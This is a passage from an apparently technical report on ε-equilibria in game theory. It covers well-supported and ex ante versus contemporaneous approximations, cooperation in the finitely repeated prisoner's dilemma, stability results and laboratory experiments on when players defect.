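The row player always gets 1 more from Bottom, and the column player always gets 1 more from Right. Suppose the column player always chooses Right and the row player chooses Top with probability ε. The row player then loses ε on average, so this is an ε-equilibrium. But each time the row player chooses Top, they lose 1 point, the most they can lose by choosing one row over the other. If Top were 100 points worse instead of 1, the row player could still choose it one time in 10,000 in a 0.01-equilibrium.

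*Approximate Well-supported Nash Equilibria Below Two-thirds* (2012) describes this as a drawback of plain ε-equilibrium, which lets players use strategies arbitrarily far from a best reply. Daskalakis (2013), in *On the Complexity of Approximating a Nash Equilibrium*, makes the same point about relative errors, where ε is a share of the best available payoff instead of a fixed amount. The remedy is the well-supported ε-equilibrium. It requires that

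uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) − ε, for every action aᵢ that player i uses with positive probability and every alternative a.

Every action that a player takes with positive probability must therefore be nearly optimal, however small that probability is. In the example, this excludes Top for any ε below 1. Players with pure strategies take each of their actions with certainty, so for them the plain and well-supported versions are the same.

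Every well-supported ε-equilibrium is also a plain one, but a plain one need not be well-supported. *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) shows that, with n players and payoffs between 0 and 1, a plain ε-equilibrium can be turned into a well-supported one with a tolerance of the order of n√ε. The square root appears because a player who loses at most ε on average can put a probability of at most √ε on actions that are worse than the best by √ε or more. Each player who drops those actions shifts the other players' payoffs by a similar amount, so the tolerance also grows with n. Guaranteeing a well-supported tolerance of about 0.01 this way requires a plain ε of the order of 0.0001, or less when there are many players.

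The change of definition matters in the traveller's dilemma. If both travellers toss a fair coin between claiming 99 and 100, each earns on average within 0.75 of the best reply. But against such an opponent, claiming 100 earns an average of only 98.5, while claiming 99 earns 100. For the coin toss to be a well-supported approximate equilibrium, ε must therefore be at least 1.5, whereas an ε of 1 is enough for both to claim 100 with certainty.

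The difference between the plain and well-supported versions matters less in the repeated dilemma, as long as the players choose whole plans in advance and measure the gain ex ante. In the randomised plan for 100 rounds, each player draws grim trigger to the end with probability 1/3, and grim trigger earns 1/3 of a point less than the best reply. The well-supported version therefore needs an ε of 1/300 per round, compared with 1/900 for the plain version. With the longer build-up that makes the players certain to cooperate for 90 rounds, the well-supported version needs about 0.00004 and the plain version 0.00000017, both far below 1/T.

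The contemporaneous measure alone also allows some cooperation when players randomise. Cooperating in the last round always lowers a player's payoff by exactly 1, so a player who cooperates with probability ε loses only ε on average. If players must satisfy both requirements, so that after every history each move they use is within ε of the best one, then any ε below 1 leaves only defection. Players cannot cooperate in the last round with any positive probability, and the same argument then applies to each earlier round.

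Chance can make a mistake rare as well. In a Bayesian game, chance first deals each player some private information. An ex ante ε-equilibrium limits a player's average loss over all deals, while an interim one limits the loss after the player has seen what they were dealt. For example, the debaters described earlier are honest on 99 questions in a hundred and dishonest on the other. The opponent who never objects on that one question loses 0.01 on average over all questions, but 1 once that question has come up.

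Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan (2012), in *Epsilon-equilibria of perturbed games*, show that for each exact equilibrium of a Bayesian game, a slightly changed game has an ex ante ε-equilibrium close to it, even if the changed game has no exact equilibrium nearby. Their result for interim ε-equilibria, in which almost every player's loss is small given what they know, also requires the players' beliefs to be close to the original ones in a strong sense.

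### Small errors in the payoffs

A set of pure strategies is an ε-equilibrium if and only if it is an exact equilibrium of some nearby game, meaning one whose payoffs are all within ε/2 of the true ones. The "if" direction also holds for mixed strategies. If s is an exact equilibrium of a nearby game, a deviation may yield up to ε/2 more in the true game than in the nearby one, and s may yield up to ε/2 less, so no deviation gains more than ε.

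For the other direction, Mailath and colleagues construct the nearby game from a pure ε-equilibrium by raising each player's payoff from following it by ε/2 and lowering their payoff from every deviation by ε/2. No deviation gained more than ε in the original game, so none is profitable in the new one.

This direction fails for plain ε-equilibria in mixed strategies. In the small game above, changing every payoff by up to ε/2 narrows the gap between Bottom and Top by at most ε. So for any ε below 1, Bottom remains strictly better in every nearby game, and the row player never chooses Top in any exact equilibrium of those games.

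The well-supported version restores the equivalence for games where each player moves once. In such a game, the well-supported ε-equilibria are exactly the equilibria of games with payoffs within ε/2 of the true ones. If every action a player uses is within ε of the best one, changing payoffs by at most ε/2 can make all the used actions equally good and leave no unused action better. Conversely, a player who optimises exactly in one of these nearby games uses only actions within ε of the best in the true game.

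When a game has several periods, it matters again at which point one measures the payoffs. To make cooperation optimal in the last of the 460 rounds, somebody would have to add half a point to the reward for cooperating there and subtract half a point from the reward for defecting. At the start of the game each of those changes is worth about 0.005. By the ex ante measure the altered game is very close to the original, while by the rewards in the last round it is a different game. Mailath and colleagues conclude that an analyst who wants every subgame-perfect equilibrium of every nearby game should use the contemporaneous version. They show that any pure contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium becomes an exact subgame-perfect one after changes of at most ε/2 to single rewards. In the other direction the payoffs from each history onward must be within ε/2 in total. (Their 2002 text asks only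 that each single reward be that close, which is too weak. If a signal overrates one action by ε/2 and underrates another by ε/2 in each of 100 rounds, a player who relies on it can lose 100ε.)

Errors in a reward signal have an effect similar to that of imperfect optimisation, and the two add up. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2023), in *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, study games that are too complex to write down, whose payoffs an analyst estimates from simulations. If every estimated payoff is within η of the true one, and the players are within γ of a best reply in the estimated game, then they are within 2η + γ of a best reply in the true game. Payoff errors count twice because the estimate may overvalue the strategy in use by η and undervalue the alternative by η. If rewards are accurate to within 0.01 and training stops 0.02 short of the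 best reply, then ε is at most 0.04 in the true game. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) proves the 2η bound for players who optimise the estimated game exactly. Both results need the estimate to be accurate for every strategy a player might switch to, not just for those already in use.

### Is the cooperation an artefact?

The contemporaneous measure suggests an objection to Radner's account of cooperation. In the dilemma, the players' last sacrifice stays the same size however long the game is. An analyst can make it look as small as they like by lengthening the game, because this averages the sacrifice over more rounds or discounts it over more periods. Benoît and Krishna raise this problem for long games, where a gain that is small on average can be large in total.

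They therefore define a second version that limits the total gain to a fixed amount Ω. They criticise this version too, because an amount that is small compared with the payoff from the whole game may be large compared with what is left to earn near the end. They prove that cooperation can pass both tests at once, with a single Ω that is enough for every ε above zero, provided the game is long and the players are patient. But the objection still applies to cooperation in the dilemma, because without discounting, players with pure strategies need an Ω of at least 1, which is the full amount a player gives up by making the last cooperative move.

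The objection has much less force when players can cooperate in small steps. In the earlier example with a continuous choice of effort, the players ignored a total gain of 0.0001 and cooperated fully in all but the last three rounds. They didn't discount or average their gains, so 0.0001 is also the most that either could gain at the moment of deviating, in any round. Conlon's result for smooth games therefore can't be dismissed as an effect of discounting or averaging. The objection succeeds against the dilemma because its players have only two actions, so even the smallest cooperative step lowers a player's payoff by 1.

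The ex ante measure also has some merit in the dilemma itself. If the game had no last period, grim trigger would be an exact equilibrium for any δ of at least 1/3. A game that ends after 460 rounds differs from the endless one only in payoffs that are worth little at the start, so the two games are similar under the ex ante measure. Mailath and colleagues cite a general theorem by Fudenberg and Levine that every perfect equilibrium of a suitable endless game is the limit of ex ante perfect ε-equilibria of longer and longer finite versions, with ε shrinking to zero. This connection fails under the contemporaneous measure, because cooperation is an exact equilibrium outcome in the endless game but is not supported in any finite version.

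The right measure depends on when the players choose their strategies. Two people who each give a referee a program before play starts, and cannot change it, make only one decision, so they care about the gain as measured at that moment. If they are content to be within 0.01 of the best they could do, they won't mind that their programs will forgo a full point in the last round. In that case, as Mailath and colleagues point out, it is hard to see why anyone should require near-optimal play after every history, since the players can't act on what they learn during play.

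If the two players instead decide afresh in each round, a player in period 459 sees a gain of 1 and has no reason to discount it to a date long past. The other player can foresee this, so has no reason to count on cooperation in that period. It would be odd for a player to compute gains precisely but overlook that the opponent will want to defect later.

The contemporaneous version is hard to justify for its own reason: a player who has done the calculations needed to confirm that a strategy is within ε of the best usually knows the best strategy and might as well use it. Mailath and colleagues consider players who don't calculate. Evolution may remove strategies that do badly but act too weakly or too noisily to remove those within ε of the best, or players may copy others who seem to earn more without being able to see small differences. Both processes explain why players might stop near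 the optimum, but both respond to the payoff from the whole game, which favours the ex ante measure. Training an AI system on its total reward also responds to the whole-game payoff, though a trained system may reconsider its plans during play. Players might instead optimise exactly but miscalculate each strategy's payoff by a random amount. Mailath and colleagues doubt that this fits the contemporaneous version either, because players who make such errors are unlikely to carry out backward induction flawlessly.

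## Why ε must shrink as the game grows

In a fixed finite game, the ε-equilibria approach the exact equilibria as ε goes to zero. But if ε is fixed at any positive value, however small, players in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with enough rounds can cooperate in every round and still be within ε of their best replies, even though they defect in every round of every exact equilibrium.

### One game, shrinking ε

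Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, distinguish between strategies that are almost at equilibrium and strategies that are near one. In an ε-equilibrium the players are almost at equilibrium, because no player can gain more than ε by deviating. They are near an exact equilibrium if small changes to their probabilities would produce one. An ε-equilibrium can be far from every exact equilibrium, even when ε is small.

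In a fixed finite game, every ε-equilibrium is close to an exact equilibrium once ε is small enough. Suppose this were false. Then for some distance d there would be a sequence of ε-equilibria, with ε shrinking to zero, that all lie at least d away from every exact equilibrium. Each is a finite list of probabilities between 0 and 1, and any infinite sequence of such lists has a subsequence that converges to a limit (a property called compactness). Average payoffs change continuously with the probabilities, so the most that anyone could gain by deviating at the limit is the limit of the earlier gains, which is zero. The limit is therefore an exact equilibrium, which contradicts the assumption that the strategies approaching it all stay at least d away from every exact equilibrium.

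For pure strategies, Mailath and colleagues use a simpler argument to show that only the subgame-perfect equilibria remain when ε is below some positive threshold. A finite game has finitely many combinations of pure strategies. In each combination that isn't subgame-perfect, some player could gain a positive amount by deviating after some history. Since there are finitely many of these gains, the smallest is positive, and any ε below it excludes all of these combinations.

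Neither argument gives a practical value for ε. When the players randomised, even an ε of 10⁻⁴⁸ was too large to rule out cooperation in the 100-round dilemma.

Both arguments also need the game to be finite. If a player may name any number below 1 and receives that number, then for every positive ε some choice is within ε of 1, but no choice is best. Something similar can happen with infinitely many players. *Symmetry Equilibria and Approximate Equilibria in Games with Countably Many Players* describes a game that has ε-equilibria for every positive ε but no exact equilibrium.

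### One ε, longer and longer games

Every finite game has a small enough ε, but no single ε is small enough for every finite game. The repeated dilemma is an example. For each ε, the table gives the shortest game in which players with pure strategies can cooperate in every round, if they measure gains from the start of play. In the middle column, ε limits the average gain per round. In the last column, it limits the total gain, with each round worth 0.99 of the round before.

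| ε | Rounds needed, gain averaged | Rounds needed, gain discounted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 231 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 460 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 689 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 1,376 |

In every row, some game length is sufficient. With averaging, making ε ten times smaller means the game must be ten times longer. With discounting, it adds only about 229 rounds, because the present value of the last round falls exponentially as the game gets longer.

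Mailath and colleagues point out that Radner, too, found cooperation at ever smaller values of ε by lengthening the game as ε fell. Showing that ε is small enough for a short game therefore doesn't show that it is small enough for a longer one. The same applies to a debate that gets deeper while the debaters' training gets no more accurate.

### Where the cooperation comes from

*Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games* (Fudenberg and Levine 2008, a reprint of their 1983 paper) proves the theorem mentioned earlier. The subgame-perfect equilibria of an endless game are the limits of perfect ε-equilibria of its finite versions as those versions get longer and ε shrinks.

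The theorem requires the endless game to be continuous at infinity, which means that events in the distant future make little difference to payoffs as valued at the start. To state this precisely, let πᵢ(s|h) be player i's payoff from history h onward if everyone follows the strategies s, valued at the time of h. For each t, consider all histories h of length t and all pairs of strategy sets s and s′, and take the largest possible value of

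δᵗ · |πᵢ(s|h) − πᵢ(s′|h)|.

The game is continuous at infinity if, for every player, this largest value goes to zero as t grows. Discounting at a constant rate ensures this if single-round payoffs stay within fixed limits.

An exact equilibrium of the endless game becomes an approximate one when the game stops after R rounds. In the endless game, no deviation gains anything overall, so a deviation that gains something in the first R rounds must lose at least as much later. Continuity at infinity limits how much anyone can lose after round R. The shortened game ends before those losses occur, but the same limit still applies to what a deviation can gain.

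In the dilemma, a player's payoff in a single round lies between −1 and 3. With δ at 0.99, the rounds after R can therefore change a player's total payoff, valued at the start, by at most 4 · 0.99ᴿ/0.01. This bound falls below 0.01 when R reaches 1,055, so every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the endless dilemma, cut off after 1,055 rounds, is an ex ante perfect 0.01-equilibrium of the finite game. Grim trigger needs only 460 rounds, but the larger figure covers every equilibrium of the endless game, including very unequal ones. Near-optimal players can cooperate in a long finite dilemma because patient players can cooperate in an exact equilibrium of the endless one.

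For the other direction, Mailath and colleagues adapt a proof by Fudenberg and Levine. They consider a sequence of ex ante perfect ε-equilibria in which ε goes to zero and the players' probabilities after each history converge. If the limit weren't subgame-perfect, a player could deviate after some history and gain an amount γ, valued at the start. Far enough along the sequence, the strategies differ noticeably from the limit only in periods so distant that they hardly affect payoffs. The same deviation would therefore still gain at least γ/2 when ε is at most γ/4, so those strategies couldn't be an ex ante perfect ε-equilibrium.

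Some games change much less when their last period disappears. In Rubinstein's bargaining game, two people take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, and every refusal delays the payment. If each period of delay reduces the sum's value to them by 10% and they can bargain forever, the first proposer gets about 52.6% in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. If they instead have only 45 periods, and any division is possible in the last one, optimal play until then still gives the first proposer a share within one percentage point of 52.6%. This is because the range of possible shares shrinks by 10% with each step back from the last period. In the dilemma, by contrast, a little freedom in the last round can determine whether players cooperate or defect in all the rounds before it.

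The take-or-pass game of Mailath and colleagues shows why continuity at infinity matters. The later both players plan to take, the smaller the ex ante ε their plans require. But as the planned period gets later, the plans converge to one in which both players pass for ever and get nothing. Either could gain ½ by taking at once, so the limit is not an ε-equilibrium for any ε below ½.

Payoffs averaged over an endless game also violate the condition, since no finite number of rounds affects the average. Results such as Sorin's for undiscounted games therefore need separate proofs.

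A finite game can also approximate an infinite one by offering fewer actions, such as prices in whole dollars instead of any price. Fudenberg and Levine (1986), in *Limit Games and Limit Equilibria*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for the equilibria of a game to be limits of ε-equilibria of games with smaller sets of strategies. Some tolerance is natural because a firm's ideal price may lie between two whole dollars, and the closest whole-dollar price may be slightly worse.

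### How small is small enough?

In games with three or more players, an ε-equilibrium may be far from any exact equilibrium unless ε is extremely small. Etessami and Yannakakis construct four-player games that each have a single exact equilibrium and an ε-equilibrium at distance 1 from it. Distance here is the largest difference in any one probability, so 1 is the maximum. The number of digits needed to write down ε in these games grows exponentially with the size of the game, measured by the number of digits needed to write down all its payoffs. With three players, the distance is almost 1.

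In a two-player game, the average payoff from an action depends on the opponent's probabilities. With a third player, it can depend on the probability that two opponents both take particular actions, which is the product of their separate probabilities. Etessami and Yannakakis use these products to build games whose equilibrium probabilities must equal the results of a chosen calculation. To get a tiny number t, they start from ½ and square it repeatedly. Ten squarings give 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, which is less than 10⁻³⁰⁸. Each further squaring doubles the number of digits but enlarges the game only modestly.

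The game is then set up so that one player uses two actions, A and B, with probabilities proportional to t and 2t. A fourth player, whose choice affects nobody else, names either A or B and gets 1 if the first player takes that action. In the exact equilibrium, the fourth player always names B. Always naming A instead lowers the fourth player's average payoff by less than t, so the result is still an ε-equilibrium for an ε below 10⁻³⁰⁸, although the fourth player's behaviour is completely different. Requiring a well-supported equilibrium doesn't rule this out, because the payoff from naming A is within t of the best available.

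These games rule out any general guarantee that treats, say, 10⁻¹⁰⁰ as a small enough ε for games of moderate size. But they are contrived, and the fourth player's choice has almost no effect on anybody's payoff. They don't suggest that typical three-player games behave this badly.

Checking whether an approximate equilibrium is near an exact one is not easy either. Etessami and Yannakakis show that in three-player games, approximating even one probability in an exact equilibrium to within any fixed error below ½ is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem, which asks whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers is at most a given whole number. When they wrote, whether that problem belongs to NP had been an open question since the 1970s. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly.

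The problem is milder in two-player games. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that for any distance d, there is an ε small enough that every ε-equilibrium lies within d of an exact equilibrium. The number of digits in this ε grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the number of digits in d.

Their proof starts from an ε-equilibrium and separates the actions that a player uses with probability above √ε from the rest. The payoff of each frequently used action must be within √ε of the best action's, since otherwise the player could gain more than ε by switching from that action to the best one. The next step is to look for nearby strategies in which the frequently used actions fall short of the best by at most z and the other actions have probability at most z. With two players, these conditions involve no products of unknown probabilities, so finding the smallest z is a linear programme.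 This smallest z is at most √ε, and it is a fraction with a limited number of digits. If ε is so small that √ε lies below every positive fraction with that few digits, then z must be zero, and the strategies that achieve it form an exact equilibrium.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds for games with many rounds, because the size of the game includes every entry in the table of whole-game strategies. A strategy for the three-round dilemma must specify a move after each of 21 histories, so each player has 2²¹ pure strategies, about two million. A fourth round raises the number of histories to 85.

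Even in a small two-player game, the distance from an approximate equilibrium to the nearest exact one can shrink much more slowly than ε. Suppose each player can act safely or riskily, and both lose 1 if both act riskily but nothing otherwise. In an exact equilibrium, at least one player always acts safely. If each acts riskily with probability √ε, each loses ε on average and could gain at most ε by changing strategy. When ε is 0.0001, the players are 0.01 away from the nearest exact equilibrium, which is 100 times ε. When ε is 0.000001, they are 0.001 away, which is 1,000 times ε.

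### Stable games

In some games, ε-equilibria stay close to exact ones even when ε is not absurdly small. Awasthi and colleagues' approximation-stable games are the strictest example, since all their ε-equilibria must lie near a single exact one. Balcan and Braverman (2018), in *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games*, argue that this condition excludes most common games, and they allow several exact equilibria. They call a two-player game (ε, Δ)-perturbation-stable if, whenever each payoff changes by at most ε, every equilibrium of the changed game lies within Δ of some equilibrium of the original. They prove that this holds exactly when every well-supported 2ε-equilibrium of the original game lies within Δ of some exact equilibrium.

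A coordination game shows the difference. Two players each choose A or B, and both get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. The exact equilibria are both choosing A, both choosing B, and both tossing a fair coin. These are far apart, so the game fails Awasthi and colleagues' condition. But in a well-supported ε-equilibrium with ε below 1, a player can use both letters only if the other chooses each with a probability within ε/2 of one half. So either both players choose the same letter with certainty, or both choose each letter with a probability within ε/2 of one half. Every such equilibrium is therefore close to an exact one.

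Balcan and Braverman mention variants of matching pennies, identical-interest games and public goods games as examples of stable games. In a simple public goods game, two players each decide whether to keep a dollar or put it into a pot, which grows by half before they share it equally. A player who contributes the dollar gets back only 75 cents of it, whatever the other does. If ε is one cent, a player can contribute at most 4% of the time in any ε-equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma is stable for the same reason if the players meet only once. Cooperating always lowers a player's payoff by 1, so each player can cooperate with probability at most ε. But this stability can disappear when the same players repeat the game many times.

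Every game is stable to some degree, because no two strategies are more than 1 apart, so what matters is how Δ compares with ε. In the best cases, Δ is at most a modest multiple of ε. At the other extreme, Balcan and Braverman show how to embed any two-player game in one where Δ is of the order of ε^(1/4). An ε-equilibrium of the new game then gives an approximate equilibrium of the old one, with a tolerance also of the order of ε^(1/4). Stability of that degree therefore does little to make equilibria easier to find. It is also not very restrictive, since Δ is of the order of 0.1 when ε is 0.0001.

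### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, the distance is at most proportional to ε without any special assumption. Such a game has a value, the payoff that the first player can guarantee and the second can prevent them from exceeding. The first player's optimal strategies are those that guarantee the value. For each such game there is a constant C such that any strategy whose guarantee is δ below the value is within Cδ of an optimal strategy. In an ε-equilibrium, δ is at most 2ε, so the distance is at most 2Cε.

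The case of a player with two actions, Top and Bottom, shows why. Let p be the probability of Top. Against each of the opponent's actions, the player's average payoff is a straight line in p, and the guarantee at each p is the height of the lowest line. The graph of the guarantee is therefore made of straight pieces, with a single peak or a flat top, and it never gets flatter as one moves away from the top. The shortfall is therefore at least the distance from the top multiplied by the slope of the gentlest piece leading down from it, and C is 1 divided by that slope. With more actions, the graph is a surface with finitely many flat faces, so there is again a gentlest slope.

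That slope can be very gentle. Consider the following game, where the entries are the row player's payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0.51 |

If the row player chooses Top with probability p, the average payoff is p against Left and 0.51 − 0.01p against Right. The lower of the two is highest when p is about 0.505, which guarantees about 0.505. Always choosing Top guarantees 0.5, so a row player who goes from choosing Top about half the time to choosing it every time loses less than 0.005 of the guarantee. In this direction C is 100, and it would be a million if the payoff of 0.51 were 0.500001. In the other direction C is 1, because lowering p by 0.01 lowers the guarantee by 0.01.

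Large constants can also build up as a game gains actions, even without nearly equal payoffs. Suppose the row player has 20 risky actions, numbered 1 to 20, and a safe action whose payoff is always 0. The column player has 20 actions, also numbered 1 to 20. Column action 1 gives risky action 1 a payoff of −1. Each later column action k gives risky action k a payoff of −1 and risky action k − 1 a payoff of 2. All other payoffs are 0.

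The game's value is 0, and the row player's only optimal strategy is to always play the safe action. Any use of risky action 1 would lose to column action 1. Without risky action 1, any use of risky action 2 would lose to column action 2, and so on up to action 20.

If the row player accepts a shortfall of ε, risky action 1 can have probability up to ε. That action pays 2 against column action 2, so risky action 2 can have probability up to 3ε, risky action 3 up to 7ε, and the bound roughly doubles each time. Over 20 risky actions, the probabilities can add up to 2,097,130ε. This total reaches 1 when ε is about 0.00000048, so the row player can then drop the safe action completely, which is as far as possible from the only optimal strategy. So even in zero-sum games, ε may have to shrink exponentially as the game grows to keep the players' strategies near optimal ones. Keeping the guaranteed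 payoff near optimal doesn't require this, because with these probabilities the row player never plays safe but still loses at most 0.00000048 on average, whatever the column player does.

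## What people and language models do when the last round is known

People who play a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round usually cooperate for part of it. *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) reviews ten-round experiments in which most players with some practice cooperated at first, began to defect around the fifth round and rarely cooperated after the eighth. No exact equilibrium of the game allows this. An ε-equilibrium does, but so do several theories in which players optimise exactly and are slightly unsure about the game or each other. These theories differ on when cooperation should end and what should make it last.

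### Shorter and shorter stages

Friedman and Oprea tested a prediction based on ε-equilibrium. Students played in pairs for 60-second periods, changed partners after each period and earned 5 cents a point. Over a full period, mutual cooperation paid each player 10 points and mutual defection paid each 4 or 8, depending on the game. If only one player defected, the defector earned 14 or 18 and the cooperator earned 0. In some sessions, players could switch at any moment and saw each other's moves immediately. In others, each period had eight stages, and players saw each other's choices only when a stage ended.

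The prediction assumes that each player picks a time to stop cooperating and defects before then only if the other player defects first. Responding to a defection takes a fraction τ of the period. A player who plans to stop later than the opponent earns at most (x + y − 10)τ points less than the best reply would, however much later the planned time is. A player who stops too early loses more the earlier they stop. So when reactions are fast, planning to cooperate to the end is close to a best reply to any stopping time. Friedman and Oprea take this idea from Radner.

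Many ε-equilibria fit this description, so Friedman and Oprea narrow them down. They keep only those in which every stopping time in use does at least as well as cooperating to the end, and they assume that stopping times are spread evenly over the last part of the period. The median pair should then cooperate for this share of the period:

1 − √2 · xτ/(10 − y).

With eight stages, τ is 1/8. In continuous time, the students took about 0.6 seconds to respond to a defection, so τ is about 0.01. The table compares the formula with the median rates of mutual cooperation after the first 12 periods.

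| x, y | Eight stages, predicted | Eight stages, observed | Continuous, predicted | Continuous, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 4 | 58.8% | 75.0% | 96.7% | 93.1% |
| 18, 4 | 47.0% | 50.0% | 95.8% | 89.0% |
| 14, 8 | 0% | 0% | 90.1% | 90.5% |
| 18, 8 | 0% | 0% | 87.3% | 81.1% |

Friedman and Oprea then ran new sessions with x = 18 and y = 4 and varied the number of stages. The formula gives no cooperation for 2 or 4 stages, 72% for 15, 86% for 30 and 93% for 60. The observed medians were close to these values. The new sessions are a stronger test of the formula than the first ones, because Friedman and Oprea had already seen the first results when they derived it.

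ε explains less of the formula's success than it seems to. With eight stages and x = 14, a player who defects only in the last stage gains half a point whether y is 4 or 8, so a tolerance of half a point permits full cooperation in both cases. Yet the median pair cooperated for 75% of the period when y was 4 and not at all when y was 8. The difference comes from what a player risks by ending cooperation too early. Mutual cooperation is worth 6 points a period more than mutual defection when y is 4, but only 2 more when y is 8. The formula accounts for this through its assumptions about which stopping times people use. Friedman and Oprea acknowledge that other ε-equilibria would give other predictions.

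### Defection moves earlier with practice

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether practice makes people defect sooner. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five of them, with 340 participants, and ran a new one at New York University. The students in the new experiment played 20 or 30 matches, each against a new partner. Each match had four or eight rounds, and the students knew the number from the instructions. Mutual cooperation paid 51 points a round and mutual defection 39. Defecting alone paid 63 and left the other player with 22 when the temptation was mild, and paid 87 and left the other with 5 when it was strong.

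Embrey and colleagues measure the risk of cooperating by assuming that the other player will either play grim trigger or always defect, then calculating how likely grim trigger must be for a player to do equally well with either strategy. This probability is the "break-even belief" in the table, and the other columns give the share of players who cooperated.

| Temptation, rounds | Break-even belief | First round, matches 1–15 | First round, matches 16–30 | Last round, matches 1–15 | Last round, matches 16–30 |
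|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, 8 | 19% | 79.7% | 88.2% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Mild, 4 | 41% | 49.0% | 45.2% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Strong, 8 | 41% | 49.3% | 57.1% | 7.9% | 4.0% |
| Strong, 4 | 100% | 29.1% | 19.5% | 4.1% | 3.2% |

The two middle games have the same break-even belief, and their first-round cooperation rates do not differ significantly. So the extra steps of backward induction alone don't explain why eight rounds produce more cooperation than four. The tolerance needed for full cooperation doesn't explain the pattern either, since it is 3 points a round in the mild four-round game and 4.5 in the strong eight-round one.

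Earlier studies disagreed because players learn in two ways. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice they settle on a threshold strategy, in which they cooperate until a chosen round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. In the mild eight-round game, the share of play that fitted such a strategy rose from 57% in the first match to 89% in the last. This change removes many early defections. But among pairs who start by cooperating, the first defection comes sooner with practice. The round in which it most often occurred moved about one round earlier for every ten matches.

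The combined effect can make a short experiment misleading. In that game, average cooperation rose from 48% in the first match to 61% in the eighth, then fell to 52% in the thirtieth.

A fixed tolerance fits these results badly. Cooperating in the last round is the mistake that an ε-equilibrium most obviously allows, and it almost disappeared. In the mild game, it would have cost a student 12 points, or 3.6 cents in most sessions. Friedman and Oprea's students gave up smaller amounts. In continuous time, 48% of their records show no break from mutual cooperation, although defecting just before the end would have gained a student less than half a cent. People may ignore half a cent but take three or four, though timing a defection to the last half-second is also hard.

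A fixed tolerance also does not explain why the first defection keeps moving earlier. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and used it to simulate 1,000 matches. In the mild eight-round game, first-round cooperation stayed above 80% for a long time but was still falling at the end, when fifth-round cooperation was down to 9%. In the other three games, cooperation soon fell below 10%. Where cooperation lasted, some of the most popular strategies earned only slightly less than the best available. These small losses seem to have slowed the students' learning but not stopped it.

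### Theories in which the players optimise exactly

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, assume a small probability p that the row player can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Once the row player does anything that tit-for-tat would not, the column player knows that the row player is an ordinary maximiser, and both defect from then on. An ordinary row player who defects first therefore benefits from it in at most one round.

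Imitating tit-for-tat earns more if enough rounds remain. With n rounds left, the column player can cooperate until the row player defects. With probability p this earns the full cooperative payoff n times, and otherwise the column player suffers at most one bad round. So when n is large, the column player has good reason to cooperate, and the row player has good reason to keep imitating tit-for-tat. With the payoffs of the earlier 100-round dilemma, the row player provably does so while more than 5/p + 2 rounds remain, which is 52 rounds if p is 10% and 502 if p is 1%. The total number of rounds in which either player defects also has a limit, which depends on p but not on the length of the game. Both bounds are loose, so defection may start much later.

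Whether doubt can sustain cooperation depends on the kind of doubt. Suppose the only doubt is whether the other player enjoys mutual cooperation too much to want to defect. If just one player has this doubt, both defect throughout. If both have it, cooperation until near the end is an equilibrium, but there is also an equilibrium without lasting cooperation.

In this theory, cooperation should collapse abruptly near the end, and only a committed cooperator should cooperate in the last round. The evidence is mixed. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory directly and found that it predicted play well. In their ten-round games, first-round cooperation rose from 36% in the first match to 86% in the last, while last-round cooperation fell from 14% to zero. But Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*,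 found that cooperation declined steadily from round to round, and 27% of their players still cooperated in the last round of the last match. Some people may like cooperating. Chakraborty, in *Motives behind cooperation in finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, classes only 40–49% of participants as selfish and finds that, of the unselfish motives, a preference for efficient outcomes fits the data best.

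A slight doubt about the length of the game also makes cooperation possible in an exact equilibrium. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in repeated games*, proves that this equilibrium can be subgame-perfect even if the doubt is exponentially small. The players always know the number of rounds, T, to within a fixed margin, which is a single round in the earlier *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. They almost always know T exactly. Each also knows that the other knows it, and so on, but the number of such layers is only a small fraction of T, and backward induction from the last round to the first needs about T of them.

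Neyman also argued in 1985 that limits on the complexity of strategies can justify cooperation. Suppose each player must submit a machine with a limited number of states, each of which prescribes a move. Grim trigger needs two states. Cooperating with it for 99 rounds and defecting only in round 100 takes 100 states, because the machine has to count the rounds. A machine with at most 99 states must defect by round 99 if it defects at all, and its owner then scores at least 1 point less than by cooperating throughout. If 99 states is the limit, two grim triggers are an exact equilibrium with cooperation in all 100 rounds.

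Neither of Neyman's ideas explains the laboratory results very well. The students knew how long the game was, and eight rounds are easy to count. In Friedman and Oprea's sessions, the screen showed the time remaining. It is harder to rule out that players had a tiny doubt about what the others had understood.

Limited belief in the other player's rationality fits the gradual unravelling better. Cao (2021), in *An epistemic approach to explaining cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out what each layer of belief implies. A rational player defects in the last round. If the player also believes that the opponent is rational, and keeps believing it as long as the opponent's moves allow, they expect the opponent to defect in the last round whatever happens earlier, so they defect in the last two rounds. Each further layer of belief adds another round of defection at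 the end. If the players can hold a rich enough range of beliefs, any pattern of moves is possible before those final rounds.

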